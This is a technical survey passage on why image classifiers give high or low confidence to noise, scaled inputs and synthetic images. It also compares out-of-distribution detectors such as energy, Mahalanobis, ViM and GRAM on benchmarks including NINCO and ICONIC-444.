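Training on noise eliminated overconfidence on sampled noise, but a search could still find nearby images that the networks labelled confidently. ACET removed most of those too, without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs. Neither method changed confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10. The networks seem to have learned to recognise noise, much as the network with an added fooling-image class learned to recognise CPPN patterns. But confidence also fell on house numbers, which shows that the training affects some images that aren't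 noise.

The theorem still applies after retraining because the networks still use ReLU. ACET raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### An extra class that outgrows the others

Adding an ordinary "none of these" class doesn't escape the theorem, because its logit also grows at a steady rate and another label may grow faster. Rashid and colleagues therefore compute the extra logit from the squares of the last-layer features $h_j$:

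$$z_{\text{extra}} = \sum_j u_j h_j^2 + b, \qquad u_j > 0$$

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the probability of some ordinary label approaches 1 along a ray. That label's logit must then exceed the extra logit by an ever larger margin. The margin can't keep growing if the features stay bounded, because all the logits then stay bounded too. If the features grow without limit, the extra logit grows with their squares and eventually exceeds any ordinary logit, which is only a weighted sum of the features. Both cases contradict the assumption. For ReLU networks, the paper proves the stronger result that the extra class eventually has the largest logit along almost every ray.

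The extra class may not take the lead until the features are very large. For example, with a single feature equal to $t$, an ordinary logit of $5t$ and an extra logit of $0.1t^2$, the extra class doesn't overtake the ordinary one until $t$ passes 50. At $t = 10$ it trails by 40, and the ordinary label has a confidence of practically 100%. The proof doesn't establish which side of the crossing real images fall on.

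The experiments suggest that the squares matter little for real images. Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images and set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of normal images. When they multiplied noise by 10,000, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks accepted all of it and the networks with the squared class accepted none. A plain "none" class accepted 20% on average over five training runs, which is consistent with one run accepting all the noise and four accepting none. On unfamiliar images within the legal pixel range, the ordinary network accepted 51.1%, the squared class 6.0% and the plain "none" class 5.7%, so the improvement there evidently comes from the 300,000 training images.

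The squared logit also has a weakness. Its minimum, $b$, occurs when all the features are zero, so the squares don't help with an image that activates hardly any features.

### Predictions that approach a constant

Images of that sort are the subject of the opposite finding. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often drift towards one fixed answer as inputs become less familiar. This answer is close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimises the average training loss when the network ignores its input:

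$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

A classifier that makes the same prediction $p$ for every image has an average loss of $-\sum_k f_k \log p_k$, where $f_k$ is the share of training images with label $k$. This loss is lowest when $p_k = f_k$, so the optimal constant solution is the set of label frequencies. For ImageNet, these frequencies range from 0.057% to 0.101%. A classifier that reverted fully to this prediction would have a confidence of about 0.1%.

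Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. Training images produce features that lie mostly in a few directions, and the next layer's weights respond mainly to those directions. An unfamiliar image's features lie partly in other directions, so the weights pass on a weaker signal, which weakens further from layer to layer. The constants that each layer adds don't depend on the image, so they keep their full strength. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero to isolate the effect of the constants, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution.

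A small loss of signal has a large effect when there are 1,000 labels. Suppose a photograph gives one label a lead of 10 over 999 tied labels, and ignore the constants:

| Signal remaining | Lead | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10 | 95.7% |
| 75% | 7.5 | 64.4% |
| 50% | 5 | 12.9% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| 0% | 0 | 0.1% |

The top-1 label stays the same in every row but the last.

Kang and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simplified ReLU network with two labels, no constants and inputs of length at most 1. When a deep, wide network of this kind is trained very gradually, each layer moves towards responding to a single direction. If the features of unfamiliar inputs miss that direction at any one layer, the final output is small. If the last layer has a constant, the constant's value depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the labels. It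 matches the overall label frequencies only if those examples have the same mix of labels.

### The evidence from eight data sets

To test the idea, Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight data sets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. They measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to tell the test set from the training set. A score of 0.5 means that it can't, and 1 means that it always can. For classifiers, they measured the distance between a prediction and the optimal constant solution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

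$$D = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{f_k}$$

which is zero when the two are identical. The distance fell as the unfamiliarity score rose, for convolutional networks and transformers and under three different training losses. One of these losses makes a network predict a number together with its own uncertainty. The uncertainty went up on unfamiliar inputs, so the effect isn't just a matter of all outputs getting smaller.

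The ImageNet test used a ResNet50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Its predictions moved towards the constant on ImageNet-R, which shows the classes as paintings, toys and other renditions, and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. The features in its later layers also weakened on both sets. Small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed similar weakening, whether they used batch normalisation, layer normalisation or none.

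These results are stronger evidence that confidence moves toward the constant's 0.1% than that it gets there. *Expectation Consistency Loss* reports a calibration error above 55% for drawings of the 1,000 classes, so average confidence on them was probably above 55% too, hundreds of times higher than 0.1%. The Amazon result is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

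Kang and colleagues describe two exceptions. In one, they altered MNIST digits along the network's gradients to cause errors. The predictions were further from the constant than those for normal digits, and the features were stronger in every layer. They suggest that the alteration aligns the features with the directions the weights respond to.

The other exception involves ordinary noise. When the researchers blurred photographs of faces, the predictions of a network that estimates people's ages moved towards the constant. When they added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, the network's features grew stronger and the predicted ages went up. The researchers guess that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, noise weakens features only in networks that haven't learned to use patterns resembling that noise.

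A designer can also choose the constant. Kang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict the reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Choosing any particular label earns −3.5 on average (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4), so a network that falls back to predicting average rewards will abstain. The network abstained more often as they added more noise to the images.

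### Weak features and strong ones

Later measurements on ImageNet networks support this account for simple synthetic images but not for unfamiliar photographs. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared the feature norm, the length $\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert$ of the list of last-layer features, across a range of networks. Noise and other simple synthetic images had small norms on most of them. The paper attributes this to the lack of variation in images such as all-black ones. That explanation fits flat colours but not noise, whose pixels vary greatly. Photographs from NINCO, the hand-checked set without ImageNet objects, often had larger norms than ImageNet's own photographs.

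Other groups report that familiar images generally have stronger features than unfamiliar ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) filters out unfamiliar images partly by their small feature norms. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network with two last-layer features places images of house numbers close to the origin. *DAVIS* (2026) finds that the mean, spread and maximum of most features are higher for familiar images. Müller and Hein attribute an earlier claim of this kind mostly to simple networks and very long training. These factors may explain the CIFAR-10 result, but the conflict over photographs is unresolved.

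The norm is in any case only part of what determines confidence. If $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the weights of label $k$, the logit is

$$z_k = \lVert\mathbf{w}_k\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert \cos\theta_k + b_k$$

The neural-collapse paper describes how each image's feature vector becomes more aligned with the weight vector of its predicted label during training. A photograph of an animal with no ImageNet label may activate many features strongly and still have a feature vector that points between the weight vectors of several labels. The feature vector would then have a large norm, but the classifier's confidence would be low.

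### How both findings can be true

In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by $t > 0$ multiplies every logit by $t$. Suppose a photograph puts the top label's logit 10 above the other 999, which are tied, and static of the same overall brightness puts it only 1 above. The network's confidence is then 95.7% on the photograph and 0.27% on the static. Multiplying the static by ten raises its lead to 10 and its confidence to 95.7%, the same as the photograph's. Hein and colleagues study this case, in which the input's direction is fixed and its size grows, whereas Kang and colleagues limit the size and study unfamiliar directions.

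Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings differently. They say unlimited growth occurs only in networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and note that softmax probabilities can't diverge. This doesn't resolve the conflict for classifiers, because the theorem is about a probability approaching 1, which softmax allows. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation either, because the signal also weakened in Kang's networks without it. Rocha and colleagues add that falling back to a constant can be more dangerous than unlimited growth, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion than an absurd one. That is a fair concern about an age estimator, but a classifier's confidence of 0.1% is easy to notice unless the user sees only the top-1 label.

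The result for a particular image then depends mainly on how strongly it activates learned features, and on whether anyone has searched for it:

| Kind of image | Expected effect on the features | Observed confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaled past the legal pixel range | Grow with the scale | Reaches 99.9% on small networks |
| Weak in learned features | Shrink | About 8% for static on Inception-v4 |
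| Rich in learned features | Stay strong | Above 96% for over 25,000 texture images on ResNet50 |
| Optimised | Grow in favour of one label | Median of 88% for CPPN patterns on AlexNet |

When a rendered object is in an odd pose, the network's confidence is probably low in most cases, because the pose hides the features the network uses to recognise the object. In a few cases, confidence in a wrong label is probably high, because the pose happens to show an arrangement that the network has learned to associate with something else, such as a safety pin.

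This explanation is plausible, but it could easily become circular. If high confidence is the only evidence that an image is rich in learned features, no result could contradict the explanation. A better test would measure the features and the confidence separately on the same images.

### Does static fit the account?

Geirhos and colleagues found no sign that networks fall back on their training frequencies under noise. However, their evidence concerns top-1 labels, while the optimal constant solution concerns probabilities. A network that had reached this solution exactly would give every image the same label with a confidence of about 0.1%, rather than spread its labels in proportion to the frequencies. Under this account, a histogram of the labels would therefore have a single bar.

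The account explains less well which label wins. If only the constants remained, they would favour the most common class, but ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size, with an average of 1,281 photographs and a maximum of 1,300. Even between the largest class and the smallest, which has 732, the logits would differ by only $\ln(1300/732) \approx 0.57$. If static weakly activated a feature that added 0.6 to the logit for "doormat", this would outweigh any difference in frequency. The remaining signal can therefore determine the label while the constants keep the confidence low. This would also explain why Geirhos and colleagues found that the most frequently predicted category changed between noise and low contrast, since constants alone would favour the same category in both.

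Inception-v4's confidence on static shows that some signal remains. Hechtlinger and colleagues measured a confidence of 0.0836 for "kite", which requires a logit lead of about 4.5 if the other 999 labels tie. A confidence of 0.38, which 95% of ordinary photographs exceeded on two other networks, requires a lead of about 6.4.

Confidence also depends heavily on the number of labels. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on blurred noise is 0.825, far higher than Inception-v4's 0.0836 on static, but with only nine competing labels, 0.825 requires a logit lead of just 3.7. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of noise differ, and the scales of the two networks' logits may differ too. Still, results from networks with ten labels can't show how confident an ImageNet classifier will be.

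### Predictions nobody seems to have tested on procedural images

The simplest test would add static to a flat grey image and gradually raise the static's contrast. If size and direction both matter, confidence should start near the level set by the constants and rise with the contrast, though it may not rise very far before pixels reach black and white. Repeating the test with a hexagonal grid of equal contrast would show whether a learned pattern makes confidence rise faster. Recording the feature norm and the angle between the features and the winning label's weights at each step would provide the independent check.

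*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* suggests that classes such as "doormat" are defaults that a network keeps when an image adds no information. Another test could check whether the constants supply these defaults. If they do, setting the signal at a late layer of VGG16 to zero should produce "doormat". Dai's result for "bird" on CIFAR-10 doesn't settle this, because it concerned only the last layer's constants.

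Confidence should vary more across Perlin noise, fractals and shader images than across static. The account predicts high confidence for images that contain something like a learned texture and low confidence for the rest, but there seem to be no published feature norms for any of them. Confidence is even harder to predict for ConvNeXt and vision transformers, because their final layer normalisation largely restores the overall strength of a weakened signal. If their confidence on static is low, the direction of the features must cause most of the drop.

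## Detecting synthetic images before trusting the label

A classifier labels even random static, so some systems add a step that decides whether to use the label. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score for each image and rejects the image if the score is too low. The system can then ask a person to look, switch to a safe state or give no answer. Finding a score that is low for every unfamiliar image is hard, and some detectors that work well on photographs accept a completely black image.

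### From a score to a threshold

A detector accepts an image $x$ when its score $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. Researchers usually set $\tau$ so that the detector accepts 95% of normal images, without using any out-of-distribution (OOD) images. They then measure the share of OOD images that it also accepts, called the false positive rate at 95%, where "positive" means accepted as normal.

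Suppose the score is the classifier's confidence, and the two lowest confidences among 20 ordinary photographs are 0.31 and 0.42. A threshold of 0.42 accepts 19 of the 20, or 95%. Ten synthetic images have confidences of 0.05, 0.08, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.33, 0.41, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.97. Three of them pass, so the false positive rate is 30%. Lowering the threshold to 0.31 would accept all 20 photographs, but five synthetic images would also pass.

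Another common measure, the AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random normal image scores higher than a random OOD image, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 50%.

### Scores from the logits

The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

The energy score uses the softmax denominator instead:

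$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how the two are related:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k z_k - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Confidence depends only on how far the top logit is above the others, while energy also depends on the overall level of the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same confidence as −8, −9 and −10, but their energy scores are 2.41 and −7.59. A threshold on energy can therefore reject an image that scores poorly on every label, even if one label scores much higher than the others.

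Whether energy works better than confidence depends on the network. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven detection methods on NINCO, their hand-checked set of photographs without ImageNet objects. They measured how often each method wrongly accepted a photograph as an ImageNet object, and averaged these false positive rates over NINCO's 64 classes. On a vision transformer (ViT) pre-trained on a larger ImageNet set of about 21,000 classes, the rate was 36.9% for energy and 51.9% for confidence. On a ConvNeXt without that pre-training, it was 89.1% for energy and 64.7% for confidence.

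ReAct, a later refinement, caps unusually large features before calculating the energy. It can make detection worse. On a pre-trained EfficientNetV2, it raised the NINCO rate from 54.1% to 89.8%.

### Scores from the features

Other methods compare an image's last-layer features $\mathbf{h}$ with those of the training photographs. The Mahalanobis method calculates the average features $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ of each class $c$, and a matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ that describes how photographs vary around their class averages. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest average:

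$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c)^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c)$$

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to differences in directions where photographs of one class hardly vary. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.1 within a class, an image that differs from the class average by 3 in only the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while an image that differs by 0.3 in only the second has a squared distance of 9. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the average of all the training photographs, so differences unrelated to any class matter less.

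Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths:

$$S_{\cos}(x) = \max_c \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_c \cdot \mathbf{h}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_c\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}$$

ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines features and logits. The features of training photographs lie mostly in a limited set of directions, and ViM measures how much of a new image's feature vector lies outside them. It multiplies the length of this leftover part by a constant, chosen so that the average result on training photographs equals their average top logit. ViM then adds the result as an extra logit and runs softmax again. A higher probability for this extra "label" indicates a more unfamiliar image.

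### Seventeen simple tests

Researchers have tested detectors on noise for years, but two results for "Gaussian noise" may concern very different pictures. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks (2017)* used 10,000 images each of Gaussian and uniform noise on networks trained on CIFAR's small photographs. The Gaussian values had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so clipping set about 62% of them to exactly 0 or 1. Bitterwolf and colleagues used standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.5 for their Gaussian noise, and the low end of that range gives a grey image with faint grain.

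Their 17 synthetic tests have 400 images each:

- Four use unsmoothed noise: uniform, Gaussian, black-or-white values in each colour channel, and photographs with their pixels shuffled.
- Four use flat colour: black, white, random greys and random colours.
- Four use bands: three broad stripes in random or primary colours, and 4 to 20 horizontal or vertical stripes.
- Five use blurred noise, including one set of blobs.

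A detector fails a test if its false positive rate exceeds 10%. The researchers recommend counting failures instead of averaging the rates, because a detector can fail completely on one kind of image and still have a low average. The table gives false positive rates for three networks. "Larger" means pre-training on the 21,000 classes.

| Network | Score | NINCO photographs | Black | White | Greys | Horizontal stripes | Smooth noise |
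| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt | Confidence | 64.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60.5% | 0.8% |
| | ViM | 65.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 24.5% |
| | Mahalanobis | 65.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 27.5% |
| | Cosine | 61.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, larger | Confidence | 47.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% | 2.2% |
| | ViM | 41.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
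| | Mahalanobis | 49.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Cosine | 44.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT, larger | Confidence | 51.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| | ViM | 32.6% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Cosine | 46.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The black and white columns contain only 0% and 100%, almost certainly because resizing makes all 400 black images identical, and the white ones too, so each column in effect tests a single image.

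ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, while cosine similarity failed several on only seven. But the ranking reverses on some networks. On BiT-M, a large pre-trained convolutional network, confidence failed 11 of the 17 tests and accepted 93% of the blurred, shuffled photographs, while ViM and Mahalanobis failed none. A result for one pairing of score and network is therefore weak evidence about another pairing.

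The direction of the stripes strongly affects how many are accepted. On DeiT3, a vision transformer trained only on the standard 1,000 classes, the confidence check accepted 57.5% of the horizontal stripes and 0.5% of the vertical ones. On the pre-trained ConvNeXt, the figures were 13.5% and 0.2%. Horizontal bands of colour may resemble sky, water and sand, and ImageNet has labels such as "seashore" and "sandbar". If that is the cause, these labels should be common among the accepted images, which would be easy to check. This explanation can't hold for every network, since one EfficientNet accepted 9.5% of the vertical stripes and none of the horizontal ones.

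### How a good score can fail on a blank image

The formulas suggest why Mahalanobis and ViM might accept blank images, but what follows is conjecture. For training photographs, the average squared Mahalanobis distance to their own class average equals the number of features, because

$$\text{average of }(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c)^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c) = \operatorname{tr}(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}) = d$$

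This ConvNeXt has 1,024 features. A typical photograph differs a little from its class average in every direction, and these differences add up to a squared distance of about 1,024. A blank image might differ very little in most directions. The detector sets no lower limit on distance, only an upper one, so if the blank image's squared distance came to 700, the detector would rate it as more typical than most real photographs, although no photograph looks like it.

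ViM could fail for a similar reason. Suppose a training photograph has a top logit of 10, an extra logit of 10 and 999 logits of 0. The extra label then has a probability of 0.49. Now suppose a blank image has features that point the same way but are only a tenth as long. If we ignore the constants, its top and extra logits are both 1, and the extra label has a probability of 0.003. ViM would therefore rate the blank image as far more familiar than the photograph.

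The failures may have more to do with the direction of the feature vectors than with their length. ConvNeXt and the ViT both normalise their features before the last layer, which limits how much the length can vary. Mahalanobis also accepted all of the black-or-white channel noise on the ConvNeXt without larger pre-training, and those images are not blank. Short feature vectors remain a possible explanation, because cosine similarity, which ignores length, rejected every black and white image in the table. Calculating the distance, the leftover length and the cosine for a single black image would settle much of this.

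### Tests on a sorting machine

Confidence performs much worse, and ViM much better, on a more recent data set. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, photographed 3.1 million small objects, mostly food, as they fell past a camera in an industrial sorting machine. They trained networks on four tasks, from telling apart seven kinds of almond product to sorting 324 kinds of food. They tested 22 detection methods on other objects, ordinary photographs and 25 types of synthetic image (500 images of each type).

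The table shows false positive rates on the synthetic images for ResNet18 and a small transformer, averaged over all four tasks. The last column uses a threshold that accepts 99% of normal images. The researchers added it because a food producer can't afford to throw away 5% of good product.

| Method | At 95% | At 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| ATS | 13.1% | 20.0% |
| ViM | 14.1% | 23.9% |
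| Mahalanobis | 23.7% | 32.5% |
| GEN | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| SCALE | 53.0% | 69.4% |
| Energy | 53.8% | 68.9% |
| Largest logit | 54.2% | 69.3% |
| Confidence | 62.4% | 79.7% |

GRAM records how strongly pairs of features occur together in several layers of the network, and rejects images whose values fall outside the usual range. ATS also uses earlier layers, to set a separate softmax temperature for each image. GEN calculates a form of entropy from the largest probabilities, and SCALE rescales the features before calculating the energy. GEN and SCALE, two of the newer methods that work through the logits, improve on plain confidence by only 9 to 13 percentage points at the 95% threshold.

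The averages don't show which types of image cause the errors. ViM's 14.1% could come from accepting about one image in seven of every type, or from accepting all images of three types, half of a fourth and none of the rest. GRAM's average is low enough that even if a single type caused all of its errors, the rate for that type would be only about 11%. One type is a coloured triangle, ellipse or other simple shape on a plain blue background, but the published averages don't give its rate. Another is a normal image with its colour channels swapped. An almond in the wrong colours is still an almond, so accepting it is arguably right.

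These numbers do not apply to ImageNet classifiers. The training images used here all have the same blue background, and Krumpl and colleagues found that their features cluster much more tightly than ImageNet's, with a distance between classes 3.67 times the spread within them, against 1.31 for ImageNet. Tighter clusters favour methods based on distances. On ImageNet photographs, SCALE, ReAct and similar methods performed better than distance-based methods.

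Confidence may also be a worse detection score when there are fewer classes, because the top class then needs a smaller lead over the others to reach high confidence. Detection did improve on the tasks with more classes, but the researchers attribute this to the controlled images and the mix of fine and coarse classes.

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, provides the clearest evidence that detection results may not transfer between tasks. A large CLIP model used without further training passed all 17 of Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests when its score was a softmax over the cosine similarities. On the almond task, CLIP with the same kind of score accepted 99.4% of the synthetic images. Its AUROC was 9.6%, which means a random synthetic image outscored a random almond image about nine times in ten. The almonds were probably unfamiliar to CLIP, since it labelled only 35% of the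 almond products correctly even with improved captions.

Pre-training seems to help networks reject synthetic images, though not always. With confidence as the score, a small ConvNeXt trained from scratch on almonds accepted 85.1% of the synthetic images, while one pre-trained on ImageNet accepted 35.6%. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise found that most methods failed fewer tests on pre-trained networks. But a ViT-B with larger pre-training still accepted 86.0% on the almond task. In both studies, images that look very easy to reject can be accepted. At the 99% threshold, only GRAM, ATS and ViM kept the acceptance rate for synthetic images below 30%.

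### Pictures from image generators

Detectors designed to flag unfamiliar classes are poor at spotting realistic generated pictures. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) made 25 images of every ImageNet class with BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet, and another 25 with Stable Diffusion, which works from a text prompt. The table gives the detectors' AUROC for distinguishing these images from real ImageNet photographs, alongside results for photographs of unseen classes.

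| Score | Generated, ResNet-50 | Generated, ViT | Unseen classes, ResNet-50 | Unseen classes, ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 55.6% | 64.8% | 67.3% | 90.6% |
| Energy | 57.7% | 65.9% | 73.8% | 95.5% |
| ViM | 53.3% | 61.0% | 81.6% | 95.8% |
| GradNorm | 65.6% | 72.2% | 75.5% | 90.9% |
| DICE | 59.4% | 77.8% | 74.5% | 55.7% |

GradNorm uses the size of the gradients that would push the network's prediction towards or away from an even spread across classes. DICE removes the less important weights from the last layer. It was the best single method for generated images on the ViT, but performed close to chance on unseen classes.

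Low scores here are not necessarily a fault in the classifier. A generated beagle looks like a beagle, so "beagle" is the right label, and a system that needs only the label should accept it. Determining whether a camera took the picture is a separate problem, which these scores were not designed to solve.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues also combined several scores. They fitted a statistical model to the combinations of scores that normal images produce, and rejected images with unusual combinations. This raised the average AUROC over five kinds of unfamiliar image on the ViT from 77.6% for the best single method to 84.4%. On generated images alone, the combined method reached 78.5%, barely better than DICE.

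### Rejecting an image and recognising it

Rejection is the best possible outcome for static, but it doesn't supply the correct label for an overturned school bus. Rejecting the bus image counts as a mistake under Bitterwolf and colleagues' narrow definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) and as a success under the wider one.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels seven of 100 renders of objects in random poses, about the average in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment. A detector then rejects 56 of the 93 wrong labels and two of the seven right ones. The system now uses 37 wrong labels instead of 93, which may prevent accidents, but it recognises five objects instead of seven and returns no label for 58 images. Rejection can make the remaining labels more reliable, but recognising more objects requires a better classifier or a person to look at the rejected images.

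Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that detection is still worthwhile for such images, since raising a warning may be easier than finding the right answer. They measured how well a detector finds all corrupted photographs and, separately, how well it finds only those the classifier gets wrong. The second measure is more relevant to a bus in an odd pose, because there is little reason to reject an unusual view that the classifier labels correctly.

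Optimised images are harder to detect because a confidence threshold high enough to reject a pattern evolved to 99.99% confidence would also reject ordinary photographs. Scores computed from the classifier's features may work better, at least when the search that produced the image did not use them. On photographs altered slightly to change their label, a Mahalanobis distance averaged over all the ViT's layers had an AUROC of 85.6%, compared with 58.5% for confidence. Someone who knows which detector is in use could search for images that the classifier labels confidently and the detector accepts.

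Neither the 17 tests nor the 20 synthetic types that Krumpl and colleagues describe individually include Perlin noise, fractals, shader images or CPPN patterns. It isn't always obvious whether a detector should reject such images. A system that sorts food photographs should probably reject a drawn hexagonal grid labelled "honeycomb", but one that searches for honeycomb patterns should keep it.
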